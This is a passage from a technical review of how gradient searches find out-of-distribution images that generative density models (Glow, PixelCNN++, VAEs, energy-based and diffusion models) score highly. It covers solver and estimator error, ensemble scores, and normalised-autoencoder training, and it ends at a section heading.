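where p_Z is the latent density and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The second term is the sum of the logarithms of J's singular values, which are the factors by which F stretches space in different directions. Flows use layers whose determinants are easy to compute. Glow's affine coupling layer splits the coordinates into two groups, a and b, keeps a unchanged and replaces b with

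b ⊙ g(s(a)) + t(a)

where s and t are networks, g keeps the scale away from zero and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The layer's log-determinant is the sum of log g(s(a)). One forward pass gives the exact score, apart from rounding, and one backward pass gives its gradient.

The formula requires F to be invertible, and rounding can break this. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol et al., 2020) gives the example of a layer that multiplies a coordinate by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. After nine such layers, the outputs for the inputs 1 and 2 would differ by only 10⁻⁹, but single-precision numbers near their value of 0.137 are about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ apart. Both outputs round to the same number, so the input cannot be recovered.

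A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 encoded and decoded 10,000 images from each of several sets. The reconstruction error was infinite for every noise image, 39 per cent of tinyImageNet images, 37 per cent of texture images and 25 per cent of place images, but for no CIFAR-10 or SVHN image. Failed inversion therefore does not explain the high scores of SVHN's house-number images. A Residual Flow, which limits how much each layer can stretch or shrink space, never failed in this way, but its log-determinant is usually a random estimate.

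Behrmann and colleagues conclude that likelihoods are not meaningful where the inverse fails. Their small example supports only the narrower conclusion that the score there is no longer tied to the images the model can generate, because the forward pass still gives the correct log-determinant, 9 × log 0.1 = −20.7 nats. The example also suggests that such failures are less common at high densities, because the small singular values that make an inverse explode also lower the log-density. This is only a tendency, since large singular values in other directions can offset the small ones.

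Failures can also occur very close to real data. Behrmann and colleagues reduced face images to 32 pixel levels, then ran 200 steps of signed-gradient ascent on the reconstruction error, staying within half a level of a training face. Reconstruction failed completely in both affine models they attacked, although the altered faces looked the same as the originals. In a density search on a flow, every high-scoring x is therefore worth checking by decoding F(x) and comparing the result with x.

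### Autoregressive models

For an autoregressive model, the log-probability is a sum over pixel values:

log P(x) = Σᵢ log P( xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁ )

PixelCNN generates pixels one at a time but scores all of them in a single forward pass.

Each pixel value affects the sum in two ways, as the level whose probability the model looks up and as context for later pixels. The original PixelCNN outputs a separate probability for each of 256 levels, and looking one up is not differentiable. Back-propagation therefore captures a pixel's effect on the predictions of later pixels but misses its effect on its own probability. PixelCNN++ instead outputs a smooth curve and computes a level's probability as the area under the curve across that level's width. This area is also defined for fractional pixel values, so both effects have a gradient.

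Relaxing the pixels in this way lets the search visit images with fractional pixel levels, which the network never received as context in training. The score may be wrong for these images, so it must be recomputed after rounding. PixelCNN++ also assigns all the probability in the lower tail of the curve to the darkest level and all the probability in the upper tail to the brightest, so the score can jump when a pixel reaches either limit.

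Flows and diffusion models have the opposite problem, because they define a density over continuous values while stored images have whole levels. The usual remedy is dequantisation, which adds uniform noise u, one level wide, to each pixel during training. With pixels measured in levels, the probability of a stored image is the integral of the density over a small cube, and

log P(x) = log ∫ p(x + u) du ≥ ∫ log p(x + u) du

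Suppose a single pixel's density is 50 on one hundredth of a level and 0.1 on the rest. Ascent moves the input to the spike, where the log-density is log 50 = 3.9 nats, but the level's total probability is only 0.6, so its log-probability is −0.5. The average log-density over the noise is −2.2, which is a lower bound on that log-probability. Averaging the score over several noise draws therefore guards against spikes narrower than a pixel level.

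### Variational autoencoders

A VAE has an encoder q(z|x), which proposes codes z for an image, and a decoder p(x|z), which gives the density of the image for each code. Its log-density is

log p(x) = E_q[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never negative. The first two terms form the lower bound that software computes. The last is the gap between the bound and the true value, and it is unknown because p(z|x), the true distribution of codes for the image, is intractable.

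Gradient ascent on the lower bound can raise the log-density or shrink the gap between the two. Suppose a photograph has a log-density of −100 and a gap of 20, while an image found by the search has a log-density of −110 and a gap of 2. Their bounds are −120 and −112, so the found image scores higher even though its density is lower. If the threshold t is a quantile of the bounds on held-out images, an image whose bound exceeds t also has a log-density above t, but its log-density may not exceed the true log-densities of the same share of held-out images.

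We can get a tighter estimate by drawing K codes from the encoder, averaging the ratio p(x, z)/q(z|x) over them and taking the logarithm. The expected value of the average is the true density, so by Markov's inequality the estimate exceeds the true log-density by b nats or more with probability at most e^−b. For b = 10 that is about 1 in 22,000. This guarantee requires drawing the codes after the search has finished, because a search run with fixed codes can find images for which those particular codes give a high estimate.

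### Energy-based models

An energy-based model has log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z, where Z is the integral of exp(−E) over all inputs. Since Z does not depend on x, the gradient of the log-density is −∇E(x), and one backward pass computes it exactly.

The normalizing constant Z differs between models and between checkpoints of the same model, so a threshold set from the energies of held-out images applies only to the checkpoint that computed them. The gradient is exact, so a search has no approximation error to exploit. However, training usually compares real images with samples generated during training, and it constrains the energy very little in regions that contain neither.

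### The probability flow equation

A diffusion model starts from a process that gradually turns images into noise,

dx = f(x, t) dt + g(t) dw

where f is a fixed drift, g sets the amount of noise and w is random motion. A network s(x, t) learns the score function, which is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy images at time t. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) gives an equation without randomness that has the same distribution of images at every time if the network is exact:

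dx/dt = v(x, t) = f(x, t) − ½ g(t)² s(x, t)

Solving this probability flow equation from time 0 to the final time T carries an image x to a noise vector x_T, and the log-density is

log p(x) = log p_T(x_T) + ∫₀ᵀ div v(x_t, t) dt

The divergence, div v, is the sum of the derivatives ∂vᵢ/∂xᵢ. It measures how fast volume expands around the moving point, so its integral corresponds to the log-determinant in a flow. The same formula applies to flow matching models, which learn v directly, but these models often run time in the opposite direction, and that changes the sign of the integral.

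The calculation can be checked by hand for a one-dimensional Gaussian with variance 0.01. With f = −x/2 and g = 1, the variance at time t is σ² = 1 − 0.99e^−t and the divergence is ½(1/σ² − 1). The integral of the divergence from 0 to 10 is 2.30, or −½ log 0.01. A point at the peak, x = 0, stays there, and its log-density under the noise distribution is −0.92. Adding the two gives 1.38 nats, the correct log-density at the peak.

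### Estimating the divergence with random vectors

Computing the divergence exactly takes about 3,072 backward passes at every point along the path, one for each coordinate's derivative. The Skilling-Hutchinson estimate takes only one. The estimate is zᵀJz, where J is now the Jacobian of v and z is a vector whose entries are +1 or −1 at random. Since zᵢ² = 1 and the products zᵢzⱼ average to zero for i ≠ j, its expected value is the sum of the diagonal entries of J, which is the divergence.

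An estimate from a single draw of z also includes the Jacobian's off-diagonal entries, each multiplied by zᵢzⱼ. For example, if a 2×2 Jacobian has 1 in both diagonal positions and 3 in both off-diagonal positions, the divergence is 2, but z = (1, 1) gives an estimate of 8 and z = (1, −1) gives −4. If the search keeps z = (1, 1) throughout, it can raise its estimate by finding inputs with larger off-diagonal entries, although these entries do not affect the density.

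For a symmetric Jacobian, the variance of the estimate is twice the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries. Drawing a fresh z at each step of the ascent keeps the search from overfitting to one vector, but makes the gradient noisy. Arvinte and colleagues kept a single z for the whole search, which made the objective deterministic. When they computed the final scores, they drew new vectors at every solver step to rule out overfitting to the fixed vector.

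The gradient of this estimate takes more computation than the estimate itself. The divergence contains first derivatives of the network, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, and back-propagation must pass through every network evaluation along the path.

### Solver error

Software approximates the path and the integral in steps. Euler's method uses the velocity and divergence at the start of each step. The fourth-order Runge-Kutta method (RK4) evaluates them four times per step and combines the results.

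In the Gaussian example, the divergence is 49.5 at the data end of the path and falls to 0.75 by time 0.5. The true value of its integral is 2.30, but with 20 equal steps, Euler's method gives 25.4 and RK4 gives 5.2. Both overestimate the density because they give too much weight to the brief initial peak in divergence.

The error grows as the distribution narrows. For small variance V, the first Euler step adds about 0.25/V to the score, whereas the true integral grows only as ½ log(1/V). A search that uses too few Euler steps can therefore greatly overestimate the score near narrow spikes and move towards them. Real models may err in either direction, and the sign of the error varied in the 2023 study by Arvinte and colleagues.

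That study used RK4 with 21 steps for the gradients and 1,001 steps for the reported scores. The table gives both estimates for one example from each type of search, in nats per dimension with pixels scaled from −1 to 1.

| Image | 21 steps | 1,001 steps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test image, no search | 2.38 | 2.33 | +0.05 |
| Search near a real image | 3.77 | 3.49 | +0.28 |
| Same, favouring high frequencies | 2.41 | 2.18 | +0.23 |
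| Search in a random region | 1.37 | 1.27 | +0.10 |
| Same, using only log p_T(x_T) | 0.91 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Search over all valid pixels | 4.88 | 3.72 | +1.16 |
| Search in a latent ball | 4.67 | 6.69 | −2.02 |

Arvinte and colleagues call the fast solver a successful approximation, which is true for the unaltered photograph but not for the image found by searching over all valid pixels. The error on that image is 1.16 nats (1.67 bits) per dimension, more than the gap of about one bit between SVHN and CIFAR-10 under Glow. With the fast solver, this image also ranks above the one from the latent ball, but with the accurate solver it ranks far below.

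The latent-ball result shows the opposite risk. Its fast score is about 2 nats per dimension too low, so a program that discards images with fast scores below the threshold could discard a real counterexample. The paper notes that the scores from encoding an image and from decoding its latent vector should match but may not in practice. It does not isolate the cause of this error.

The solver and the noise process both affect the size of the error. At equal running time, Euler's method overestimated the log-density by twice as much as RK4. Arvinte and colleagues also tested two noise processes and chose the one for which the fast estimate was much more accurate.

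### What a search costs

Arvinte and colleagues report that one iteration with the 21-step solver needs about 34 seconds and 48 GB of memory on a single RTX A6000 graphics card. At that rate, 500 iterations take nearly five hours. Twenty starting images, run one after another, would take almost four days.

Intermediate results take up most of the memory. RK4 makes about 84 network evaluations in 21 steps, and back-propagation needs the internal values of each one. Arvinte and colleagues preferred a few RK4 steps to many simpler ones, partly to save memory and partly because gradients can shrink over a long chain of evaluations. The accurate solver makes about 4,000 evaluations, but scoring an image needs no gradient through the whole chain, so the program can discard each result after using it.

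Taking the gradient of log p_T(x_T) alone, as in the fifth row of the table, reduces computation by avoiding the second derivatives. Arvinte and colleagues found that in random regions this worked as well as the full objective and converged more steadily. The final score must still include the divergence.

### Two densities from one diffusion model

The same network also defines a second density, through the random reverse process that diffusion models usually use to generate images. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (Song et al., 2021) shows that the density of the probability flow equation can be computed, but that of the random process can only be bounded from below. The two densities are equal if the network's output is the exact score function of some diffusion process that ends in the chosen noise distribution. Training does not guarantee this, so claims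 about a diffusion model's log-density should specify which density they refer to.

There is also no theoretical guarantee that a small training loss keeps the density of the probability flow equation close to that of the data, according to *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022). The loss constrains the values of the score function, but the divergence depends on its derivatives. Adding a ripple of 0.001 sin(1000x) changes the values by at most 0.001 but the derivative by up to 1. *Minimax Optimality of the Probability Flow ODE for Diffusion Models* (2025) still leaves guarantees for the derivatives of a trained neural network's score function to future work.

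Such a ripple is part of the trained model, so a search that uses an accurate solver and exploits the ripple has found a real defect in the density. An inaccurate solver can miss the ripple or exaggerate it.

### Why one denoising term is a different quantity

The training loss takes much less computation. We add noise to an image at a random level and measure how well the network predicts that noise. Song and colleagues prove that when the loss is weighted by g(t)² and includes all noise levels, it gives a lower bound on the log-density of the random process, up to terms that do not depend on the network. A single noise level gives only one part of that bound.

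Even the full bound can be far from the density given by the probability flow equation. For one CIFAR-10 diffusion model, *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* reports 3.28 bits per dimension from the equation and bounds of 3.70 to 3.75, depending on the training loss. The comparison is not exact, because the bounds were computed on discrete pixel values and the 3.28 figure on dequantised images. But dequantisation raises the average number of bits, so it cannot explain the gap.

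The two-dimensional Gaussian used earlier to illustrate step sizes, with variances of 1 and 0.01, shows what a single term misses. Suppose the network is exact and the added noise has variance σ². If a coordinate has variance V, moving it a distance a from the peak raises the squared error at that noise level by

a² / (V + σ²)²

Half the integral of this increase over all σ² is a²/(2V), which is exactly how much the log-density falls. For a = 1, the log-density falls by 0.5 nats in the wide direction and 50 nats in the narrow one, a ratio of 100. At the single noise level σ² = 1, the error rises by 0.25 and 0.98, a ratio of only about 4. A search that uses only the error at this noise level will accept moves in the narrow direction that greatly lower the log-density.

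The loss can still guide a search. *Aligning Latent Spaces with Flow Priors* (2025) optimises the input of a flow matching model to lower the flow matching loss, because computing the log-density often takes too much compute. A density search could do the same over many noise levels, as long as it computed the final log-density from the probability flow equation.

### Faster estimates from 2025 and 2026

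Recent methods train a network to predict the result of many solver steps at once. In *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models*, Ai, He and colleagues (2025) add an output that predicts the average divergence over a stretch of the path. They tested this method, F2D2, on several models that generate images in a few steps. The table gives average bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images. Ordinary flow matching with 1,024 steps gives 3.12 on the same images.

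| Method | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flow matching | −111.19 | −52.85 | −24.01 | −9.93 |
| Shortcut-F2D2 | 0.20 | 2.73 | 3.26 | 3.07 |
| Shortcut-Distill-F2D2 | 1.62 | 2.38 | 2.87 | 3.12 |
| MeanFlow-F2D2 | 3.51 | 1.63 | 1.34 | 2.38 |

The first row shows the solver error from the Gaussian example at full scale. The computed density is far too high, and the error roughly halves when the number of steps doubles. At that rate, reducing the error to 0.1 bits would take about 1,000 Euler steps.

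F2D2 removes most of this error. One version matches the 1,024-step figure in eight steps, but the density is still above that figure in nine of the twelve F2D2 results. These results are averages over ordinary test images, so they do not bound the error on an unusual one. A network predicts the divergence, and nothing guarantees that the resulting densities integrate to one. Ai and colleagues used F2D2 to optimise inputs, taking a single Adam step on the starting noise to improve generated images. A search takes hundreds of steps and can move much further from the network's training inputs.

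*Few-Step Boltzmann Generators via Scalable Likelihood Flow Maps* (2026) builds on the same kind of network. *Conditional Mean Flows* (Arruda, Hasenauer and Radev, 2026) reports that its one-step densities are about as accurate as those from 200-step flow matching and make a later sampling stage about 200 times faster. That work is on statistical inference from simulations, not on images. In a search, such methods could greatly reduce the computation needed for the gradients, but the final score should still come from a solver. For example, *Carré du champ flow matching* (2025) evaluates held-out data with random trace estimates and a solver that adapts its step size to an error tolerance of 10⁻⁵.

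### Rescoring what the search returns

Let the cheap estimate be log p(x) + e(x), where e is its error. Let x̂ be the input that maximises the cheap estimate and x* the one that maximises the true log-density. Then

log p(x̂) + e(x̂) ≥ log p(x*) + e(x*) and log p(x*) ≥ log p(x̂)

Adding the two inequalities gives e(x̂) ≥ e(x*). The estimate therefore overstates the score of x̂, the input that maximises it, at least as much as the score of x*, the true best input. Even if the errors average to zero over ordinary images, the search tends to select images on which the error is large and positive.

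The remedy is to optimise with the fast estimate, then report a more accurate one computed with new random vectors. These vectors are independent of the image the search found, so the trace estimate is again correct on average. More solver steps reduce the remaining error, and there are enough steps when doubling their number barely changes the score.

The two estimates can rank images differently, so it is worth rescoring several earlier points from each run as well as the last one. When Arvinte and colleagues raised the weight on high frequencies from 0.3 to 1 for one image, the fast score fell from 3.01 to 2.91 nats per dimension, but the accurate score rose from 2.49 to 2.64.

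The held-out images that set the threshold need to be scored with the same accurate solver as the found image. Comparing a found image's 1,001-step score with a threshold from 21-step scores would reintroduce solver error. If the score exceeds the threshold by less than the spread between repeated estimates, it needs to be estimated with more random vectors before the image counts as highly scored.

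## Searches on normalising flows, autoencoders and energy-based models

Some of the earliest gradient searches for highly scored OOD images used flows and VAEs. Later researchers built a similar search into the training of energy-based models, so that the model learns to assign lower density to the inputs the search finds.

### Noise images under Glow

Pope and colleagues searched two flows, Glow and RealNVP. Each search ran for 100 steps of projected gradient ascent from the uniform noise described earlier, with the same limit of 8 levels per pixel value. One image still looked like noise after the search and reached 4.2 bits per dimension under a Glow model that averaged 3.4 on CIFAR-10 test images. Fewer bits mean a higher density, so the model scored this image below the test average.

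This is a large change, because no density model can average fewer than 8 bits per dimension on uniform noise. But the image scored 0.8 bits per dimension worse than the average test photograph, or about 2,460 bits in total, so it is not a counterexample if the threshold t is the average test score. It could be one at a lower threshold, such as the 5th percentile of the test scores, if the busiest photographs also take more than 4.2 bits per dimension.

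A counting argument shows that this search had almost no chance of reaching 3.4 bits under any model. Consider images with whole pixel levels. Probabilities add up to at most one, so no more than 2^(3.4 × 3,072) images can score 3.4 bits per dimension or better. Each of them lies within 8 levels of at most 17^3,072 noise images, because each pixel value can come from 17 starting levels. There are 256^3,072 possible noise images, so the chance that a random one has such a high-scoring image within reach is at most

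2^( (3.4 + log₂ 17 − 8) × 3,072 ) ≈ 2^−1,570

By the same calculation, a search from random noise should almost never get below 8 − log₂ 17, or about 3.9 bits. A continuous density can pass this limit only through features narrower than one pixel level. The result of 4.2 is therefore close to the best possible for this search set, and the failure to reach 3.4 is not evidence in Glow's favour. To have a real chance of reaching 3.4, the search would need to be able to move each pixel by at least 12 levels.

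The figure of 4.2 is uncertain. Pope and colleagues report in an appendix that likelihood values become unstable when the allowed change is 8 levels or more, and the noise search used 8. Behrmann and colleagues also found that Glow failed to reconstruct any of the noise images they encoded and decoded. Noise images are both complex and OOD, and later searches on a diffusion model found no complex image with a high score.

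### What hybrid training was shown to do

Most of the paper's numbers come from the opposite search, which starts from real photographs and lowers their score. Under an ordinary Glow model, this search raised CIFAR-10 images from 3.4 bits per dimension to 2.0 million. If the Gaussian latent term accounts for the whole increase, a typical latent coordinate is about 1,700 standard deviations from zero.

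Pope and colleagues then tried hybrid training, which trains the model on both ordinary images and images attacked to lower their score. This made Glow much more robust to attacks that make real images look abnormal, with attacked images averaging only 5.9 bits per dimension. They report no results for the noise search on the hybrid-trained model, so the paper does not show that hybrid training removes highly scored noise.

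A one-dimensional Gaussian example suggests that hybrid training could even do the reverse. Suppose the data have a variance of 0.01 and the attack can move each point by 0.1. The attack lowers the density by pushing points away from the centre, which raises the variance to about 0.036. A Gaussian fitted equally to the original and attacked data has a variance of 0.023. Compared with a Gaussian fitted to the original data alone, its log-density is 0.4 nats lower at the peak but 6.6 nats higher at a distance of 0.5, which is five standard deviations of the original data. Hybrid training gives higher density to unusual inputs near the data, and some of those inputs may be OOD. Repeating the noise search could show whether this happens in Glow.

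### One-step attacks on autoencoders

Choi and colleagues attacked VAEs trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST. They scored each image with the tighter estimate described earlier, using 16 codes. To raise this score, they changed what they call "rubbish inputs" with one step of the fast gradient sign method.

They measure detection by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the same probability as in the earlier table of image sets. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On the attacked inputs, a single VAE had an AUROC of 0 for MNIST and 0.001 for FashionMNIST, so almost every attacked input scored as more normal than almost every real test image.

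PixelDefend, a 2018 method for protecting classifiers, uses the same gradient ascent on a density model to undo an attacker's changes to an input before classifying it. Choi and colleagues point out that this has the opposite of the desired effect on inputs that were already OOD, because it raises their density.

### The ensemble score

Choi and colleagues proposed combining several models. They trained five on the same data from different random starting weights and scored each input x by the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion (WAIC):

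WAIC(x) = mean of log pᵢ(x) − variance of log pᵢ(x)

where pᵢ is the density under model i, and the mean and variance are over the five models. An input scores highly only if the models agree that its density is high. On the attacked inputs, WAIC had an AUROC of 1 for both data sets.

The attack raised a VAE's score, and the paper describes no search that raised WAIC itself. The variance term makes it easy to detect an input that only one model scores highly. Suppose an attack raises one model's log-density from −300 to −50 while the other four stay at −300. The mean rises to −250, but the variance is 10,000, so WAIC falls from −300 to −10,250. A perfect AUROC on such inputs shows that the attack did not carry over from one model to the ensemble, but not that an ensemble would withstand an attack on WAIC itself.

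Such a search is straightforward, because WAIC is differentiable. With M models, its gradient is

∇ₓ WAIC = (1/M) Σᵢ [ 1 − 2(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄) ] ∇ₓ ℓᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the log-density under model i and ℓ̄ is the mean. A model more than half a nat above the mean gets a negative weight, so the ascent lowers its score while raising the others, which leads towards inputs that all the models score highly. Each step takes five gradients instead of one. The large weights on outlying models also call for small steps, at least until the models agree.

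Results from the same paper suggest that such inputs exist. Even without a search, WAIC had an AUROC of only 0.766 on handwritten digits and 0.796 on Omniglot characters for the FashionMNIST models. In about a quarter of pairs, a digit scored as more normal than a piece of clothing. Choi and colleagues also fitted an ensemble of Gaussians to samples from a Gaussian and found that WAIC was highest at the centre, where the density is also highest. A search on WAIC would therefore end at the same atypical point as a search on the density.

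The ensemble did much better on the best-known failure. For Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.075 with one model to 1 with WAIC. This surprised Choi and colleagues, because WAIC does not measure whether an input is typical of the model's samples. They attribute the result to the models placing SVHN images at more varied distances from the latent origin than CIFAR-10 images.

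The balance between the two terms of WAIC also depends on the units of the log-densities, because the variance is in squared units. In the example above, the variance is 40 times the size of the mean. If we first divide the log-densities by the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the variance is 5 per cent of the size of the mean. Anyone reproducing the method needs to use total log-densities in nats to get the same score.

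### Why the rate still detected the attack

The VAE's lower bound, given earlier, equals minus the distortion minus the rate. The distortion is the reconstruction error, and the rate, KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ), measures how far the encoder's distribution of codes for an image is from the model's prior over codes. Choi and colleagues found that the rate alone, used as an outlier score, had an AUROC of 1 on the attacked inputs for both data sets.

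The distortion is usually much larger than the rate, so most of the possible gain in score comes from lowering the distortion. For example, if an input has a distortion of 300 nats and a rate of 30, an attack that reduces the distortion to 100 can double the rate to 60 and still raise the bound by 170 nats. The attacked input then has a very high total score despite its abnormal rate.

An attacker who knew that the detector used the rate would lower the rate instead. The rate reaches its minimum of zero when the encoder returns the general distribution of codes for an input. Choi and colleagues report no such attack, so the perfect result has the same limitation as the one for WAIC. The FashionMNIST figure also needs checking, because all eight rate results for that data set are identical, to the last digit, to the appendix's results for a different detector based on generative adversarial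 networks. One column is probably a copying error.

### Training on the points that a search finds

The failures so far come from searches on finished models. Training an energy-based model involves a similar search from the start. The gradient of its loss with respect to the network's weights θ is

(average of ∇_θ E over training inputs) − (average of ∇_θ E over samples from the model)

Each update lowers the energy at the training inputs, which raises their density, and it also raises the energy at the samples. If the model gives an OOD input a large share of its probability, that input should appear among the samples, and training will lower its density.

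The samples come from Langevin sampling, which is gradient ascent with added noise:

x ← x + λ ∇ₓ log p(x) + σε

where λ is the step size, ε is fresh Gaussian noise and σ sets its strength. To sample from the density, λ should equal σ²/2 and the chain of steps should be very long. Training needs new samples for every update, so in practice the chains are short and λ is often much larger.

Training an energy-based model can leave an outlier with a high probability if the sampler never reaches it. Suppose there are three possible inputs, where A and B each make up half of the training data and C is an outlier. If their energies are 1, 1 and 0, the model gives C a probability of 58 per cent. An update of size 1 with perfect sampling raises the energy of C by 0.58 and lowers the other two by 0.29, so the probability of C falls to 36 per cent. But if the sampler starts from the training data and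 never reaches C, the samples are half A and half B. The averages over the data and the samples then cancel, and the probability of C stays at 58 per cent.

*Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021) reports this failure in a two-dimensional experiment with eight clusters of data. Contrastive divergence, which starts short chains at training points, left a false peak between the clusters because the chains never reached it. Persistent contrastive divergence continues the chains from one update to the next, but they can all gather at a few peaks. The usual remedy is to restart some chains from noise. Because the restarted chains are short, the network learns to carry noise to the data in a few steps instead of learning the density.

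### The normalised autoencoder

An ordinary autoencoder compresses an input to a code and reconstructs the input from that code. Many detectors treat a large reconstruction error as a sign that an input is OOD. But autoencoders often reconstruct outliers well, including blank images and fragments of digits, because nothing in their training discourages this.

Yoon, Noh and Park used the reconstruction error as the energy E(x) of a density model, p(x) ∝ exp(−E(x)), and called it a normalised autoencoder. Inputs that the network reconstructs well have a high density. Since the total probability must be one, the network can no longer reconstruct every input well.

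A one-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose the encoder and decoder each multiply their input by w, so that the reconstruction error is (1 − w²)²x², and the data have mean zero and variance 2. An ordinary autoencoder reaches zero error with w = 1, but it then reconstructs every input and so detects no outliers. Maximum likelihood gives w² = 0.5 as one solution, which makes the error x²/4. This averages 0.5 on the data but is 25 for an outlier at x = 10.

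For images, training must search for well-reconstructed outliers. The decoder offers a good place to start, because images that it reconstructs well lie close to images that it can produce. The search therefore first looks for a promising code, decodes it and then continues in pixel space. With the settings for CIFAR-10, each update works as follows:

```
z = a stored code from earlier training (95% of the time)
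    or a random code (5%)
repeat 20 times:
    z = z - 1 * gradient of E(decode(z)) + noise
    rescale z to length 1
store z
x = decode(z)
repeat 40 times:
    x = x - 10 * gradient of E(x) + noise
update the network: lower E at training images, raise E at x
```

(The algorithm printed in the paper leaves out the current z and x on the right-hand side of the two updates, but its equations include them.)

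These chains are closer to the searches described earlier than to true sampling. With the listed CIFAR-10 noise strength of 0.02, true sampling would need a step size of 0.0002, but the pixel chain uses 10. Much of this difference compensates for dividing the error by the 3,072 coordinates, but the step is still about 16 times too large for the noise.

Before this stage, Yoon, Noh and Park trained the network as an ordinary autoencoder for 120 epochs (passes through the data). In a similar experiment on MNIST, the first images the search found after this initial training did not look like digits, although the network reconstructed them well. As training continued, the images looked more like digits, as expected if training was removing the false peaks.

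The table gives the AUROC of several models trained on CIFAR-10. IGEBM is an energy-based model that Yilun Du and Igor Mordatch published in 2019. It too trains on points from short Langevin chains, but it has no decoder to supply the chains' starting points.

| Model | Flat grey | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised autoencoder | 0.963 | 0.819 | 0.920 | 0.887 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.006 | 0.650 | 0.175 | 0.655 |
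| IGEBM | 0.192 | 0.216 | 0.371 | 0.477 |
| Glow | 0.384 | 0.222 | 0.260 | 0.419 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.074 | 0.639 |

The normalised autoencoder detects even flat grey images, which most of the other models score as more normal than photographs. IGEBM is trained on points found by search but does not detect these images, so such training is not enough by itself to detect them.

Yoon, Noh and Park made a more controlled comparison on MNIST, training on nine digits and treating the tenth as the outlier. Averaged over the ten choices of outlier, the AUROC was 0.955 when the search started from decoded codes. With the same chain settings, it was 0.679 for contrastive divergence and 0.682 for persistent contrastive divergence, so training on the points those searches found barely improved on an ordinary autoencoder's 0.677.

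The method is also sensitive to its settings. In shorter runs with the digit 9 as the outlier, removing both the search over codes and the stored codes reduced the AUROC from 0.957 to 0.839, and letting codes have any length reduced it to 0.662. The AUROC was 0.552 without the preparatory training and 0.945 after 50 epochs of it. Yoon, Noh and Park chose settings by their performance on a separate set of OOD images, so the method used some information about outliers, although the training did not.

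### A new search on the finished detector

The results in the table come from fixed sets of images. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022), Yoon, Choi and colleagues ran new searches on the normalised autoencoder and other trained detectors.

They restricted the search to changes that should leave an image OOD. Starting from an image of a house number, the search could rotate, shift, scale and shear it, or change its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. In another version, they searched over the latent codes of StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network they had trained on house numbers. The search then covered only 4, 5 or 64 dimensions, depending on the version, instead of 3,072.

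The search used the detector's score but not its gradient. At each step it proposed a small random change to the image. It always accepted an improvement, and sometimes accepted a worse image so that it could leave a local peak. A simpler method that accepted only improvements often got stuck. The search ran 5,000 chains of 2,000 steps and kept the best image from each chain. At the reported speeds, these 10 million evaluations take about an hour for an autoencoder and 26 hours for Glow on a Tesla V100 graphics card.

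The table gives the AUROC for CIFAR-10 detectors before and after the searches. The column for small pixel changes comes from a separate attack, also without gradients, that could change each pixel value by up to 0.01 of the pixel range, or about 2.5 levels.

| Detector and OOD set | No search | Small pixel changes | Geometric changes | Colour changes | StyleGAN2 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
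| Glow, SVHN | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PixelCNN++, SVHN | 0.076 | 0.078 | 0.015 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Ordinary autoencoder, SVHN | 0.080 | 0.054 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Normalised autoencoder, SVHN | 0.935 | 0.900 | 0.755 | 0.704 | 0.005 |
| Normalised autoencoder, CelebA | 0.874 | 0.803 | 0.627 | 0.343 | 0.098 |

For Glow, PixelCNN++ and the ordinary autoencoder, the searches ended at blurred images with large areas of a single colour, consistent with the tendency of these models to score simple images highly. The normalised autoencoder resisted small pixel changes fairly well, but almost every StyleGAN2 search found an image that the autoencoder scored as more normal than nearly all CIFAR-10 photographs. Some of its weaknesses were easy to find, since the worst images for other detectors often fooled it too. Training detectors against one kind of change did not protect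 them against others. GOOD, which has a guarantee against small pixel changes, fell from 0.943 to 0.565 under geometric changes to images of house numbers.

An AUROC can also be high when a model fails on individual images, because it is an average over pairs of images. Before any search, the normalised autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.935 on SVHN, yet it scored one unaltered house number as more normal than all but 11 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. That image is a counterexample even with the threshold at the 99th percentile of the test scores. The StyleGAN2 search then found an image that the autoencoder scored as more normal than all 10,000.

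### The Wasserstein version

In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, the CMS Collaboration (2025) at CERN revised the normalised autoencoder to look for unknown particles. The collaboration reports that the original training is numerically unstable and can still leave outliers that the network reconstructs well.

The original loss is the average error on the data minus the average error on the points the search finds. It can be zero even when the found points are far from the data. For example, if all the data are at 0, all the found points are at 5 and the error is 1 at both places, the loss is 1 − 1 = 0. The new version minimises the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the found points must move to match the data, or 5 in this example. Training therefore adjusts the network until the noisy ascent ends where the data are.

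The CMS Collaboration first used this distance to measure, without needing examples of outliers, the extent to which a trained autoencoder reconstructs them. It then made the distance the training objective and tested the method on simulated jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. The network trained only on jets from known physics, and the outliers were jets containing some invisible dark matter particles. The collaboration reports that training was stable and that the network detected a wide range of these jets, including some that an ordinary autoencoder missed because it reconstructed them too well. These tests measure detection of simulated jets, which is easier than withstanding a new search like the one that reduced the original method's AUROC to 0.005.

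## Searches on diffusion models

Arvinte and colleagues ran their six searches to test whether a CIFAR-10 diffusion model scores any complex image highly. They used the version of a published model that had the best test likelihoods. They measured complexity as PNG file size in bytes per coordinate, so an uncompressed image would have a complexity of 1.

### Six searches on one model

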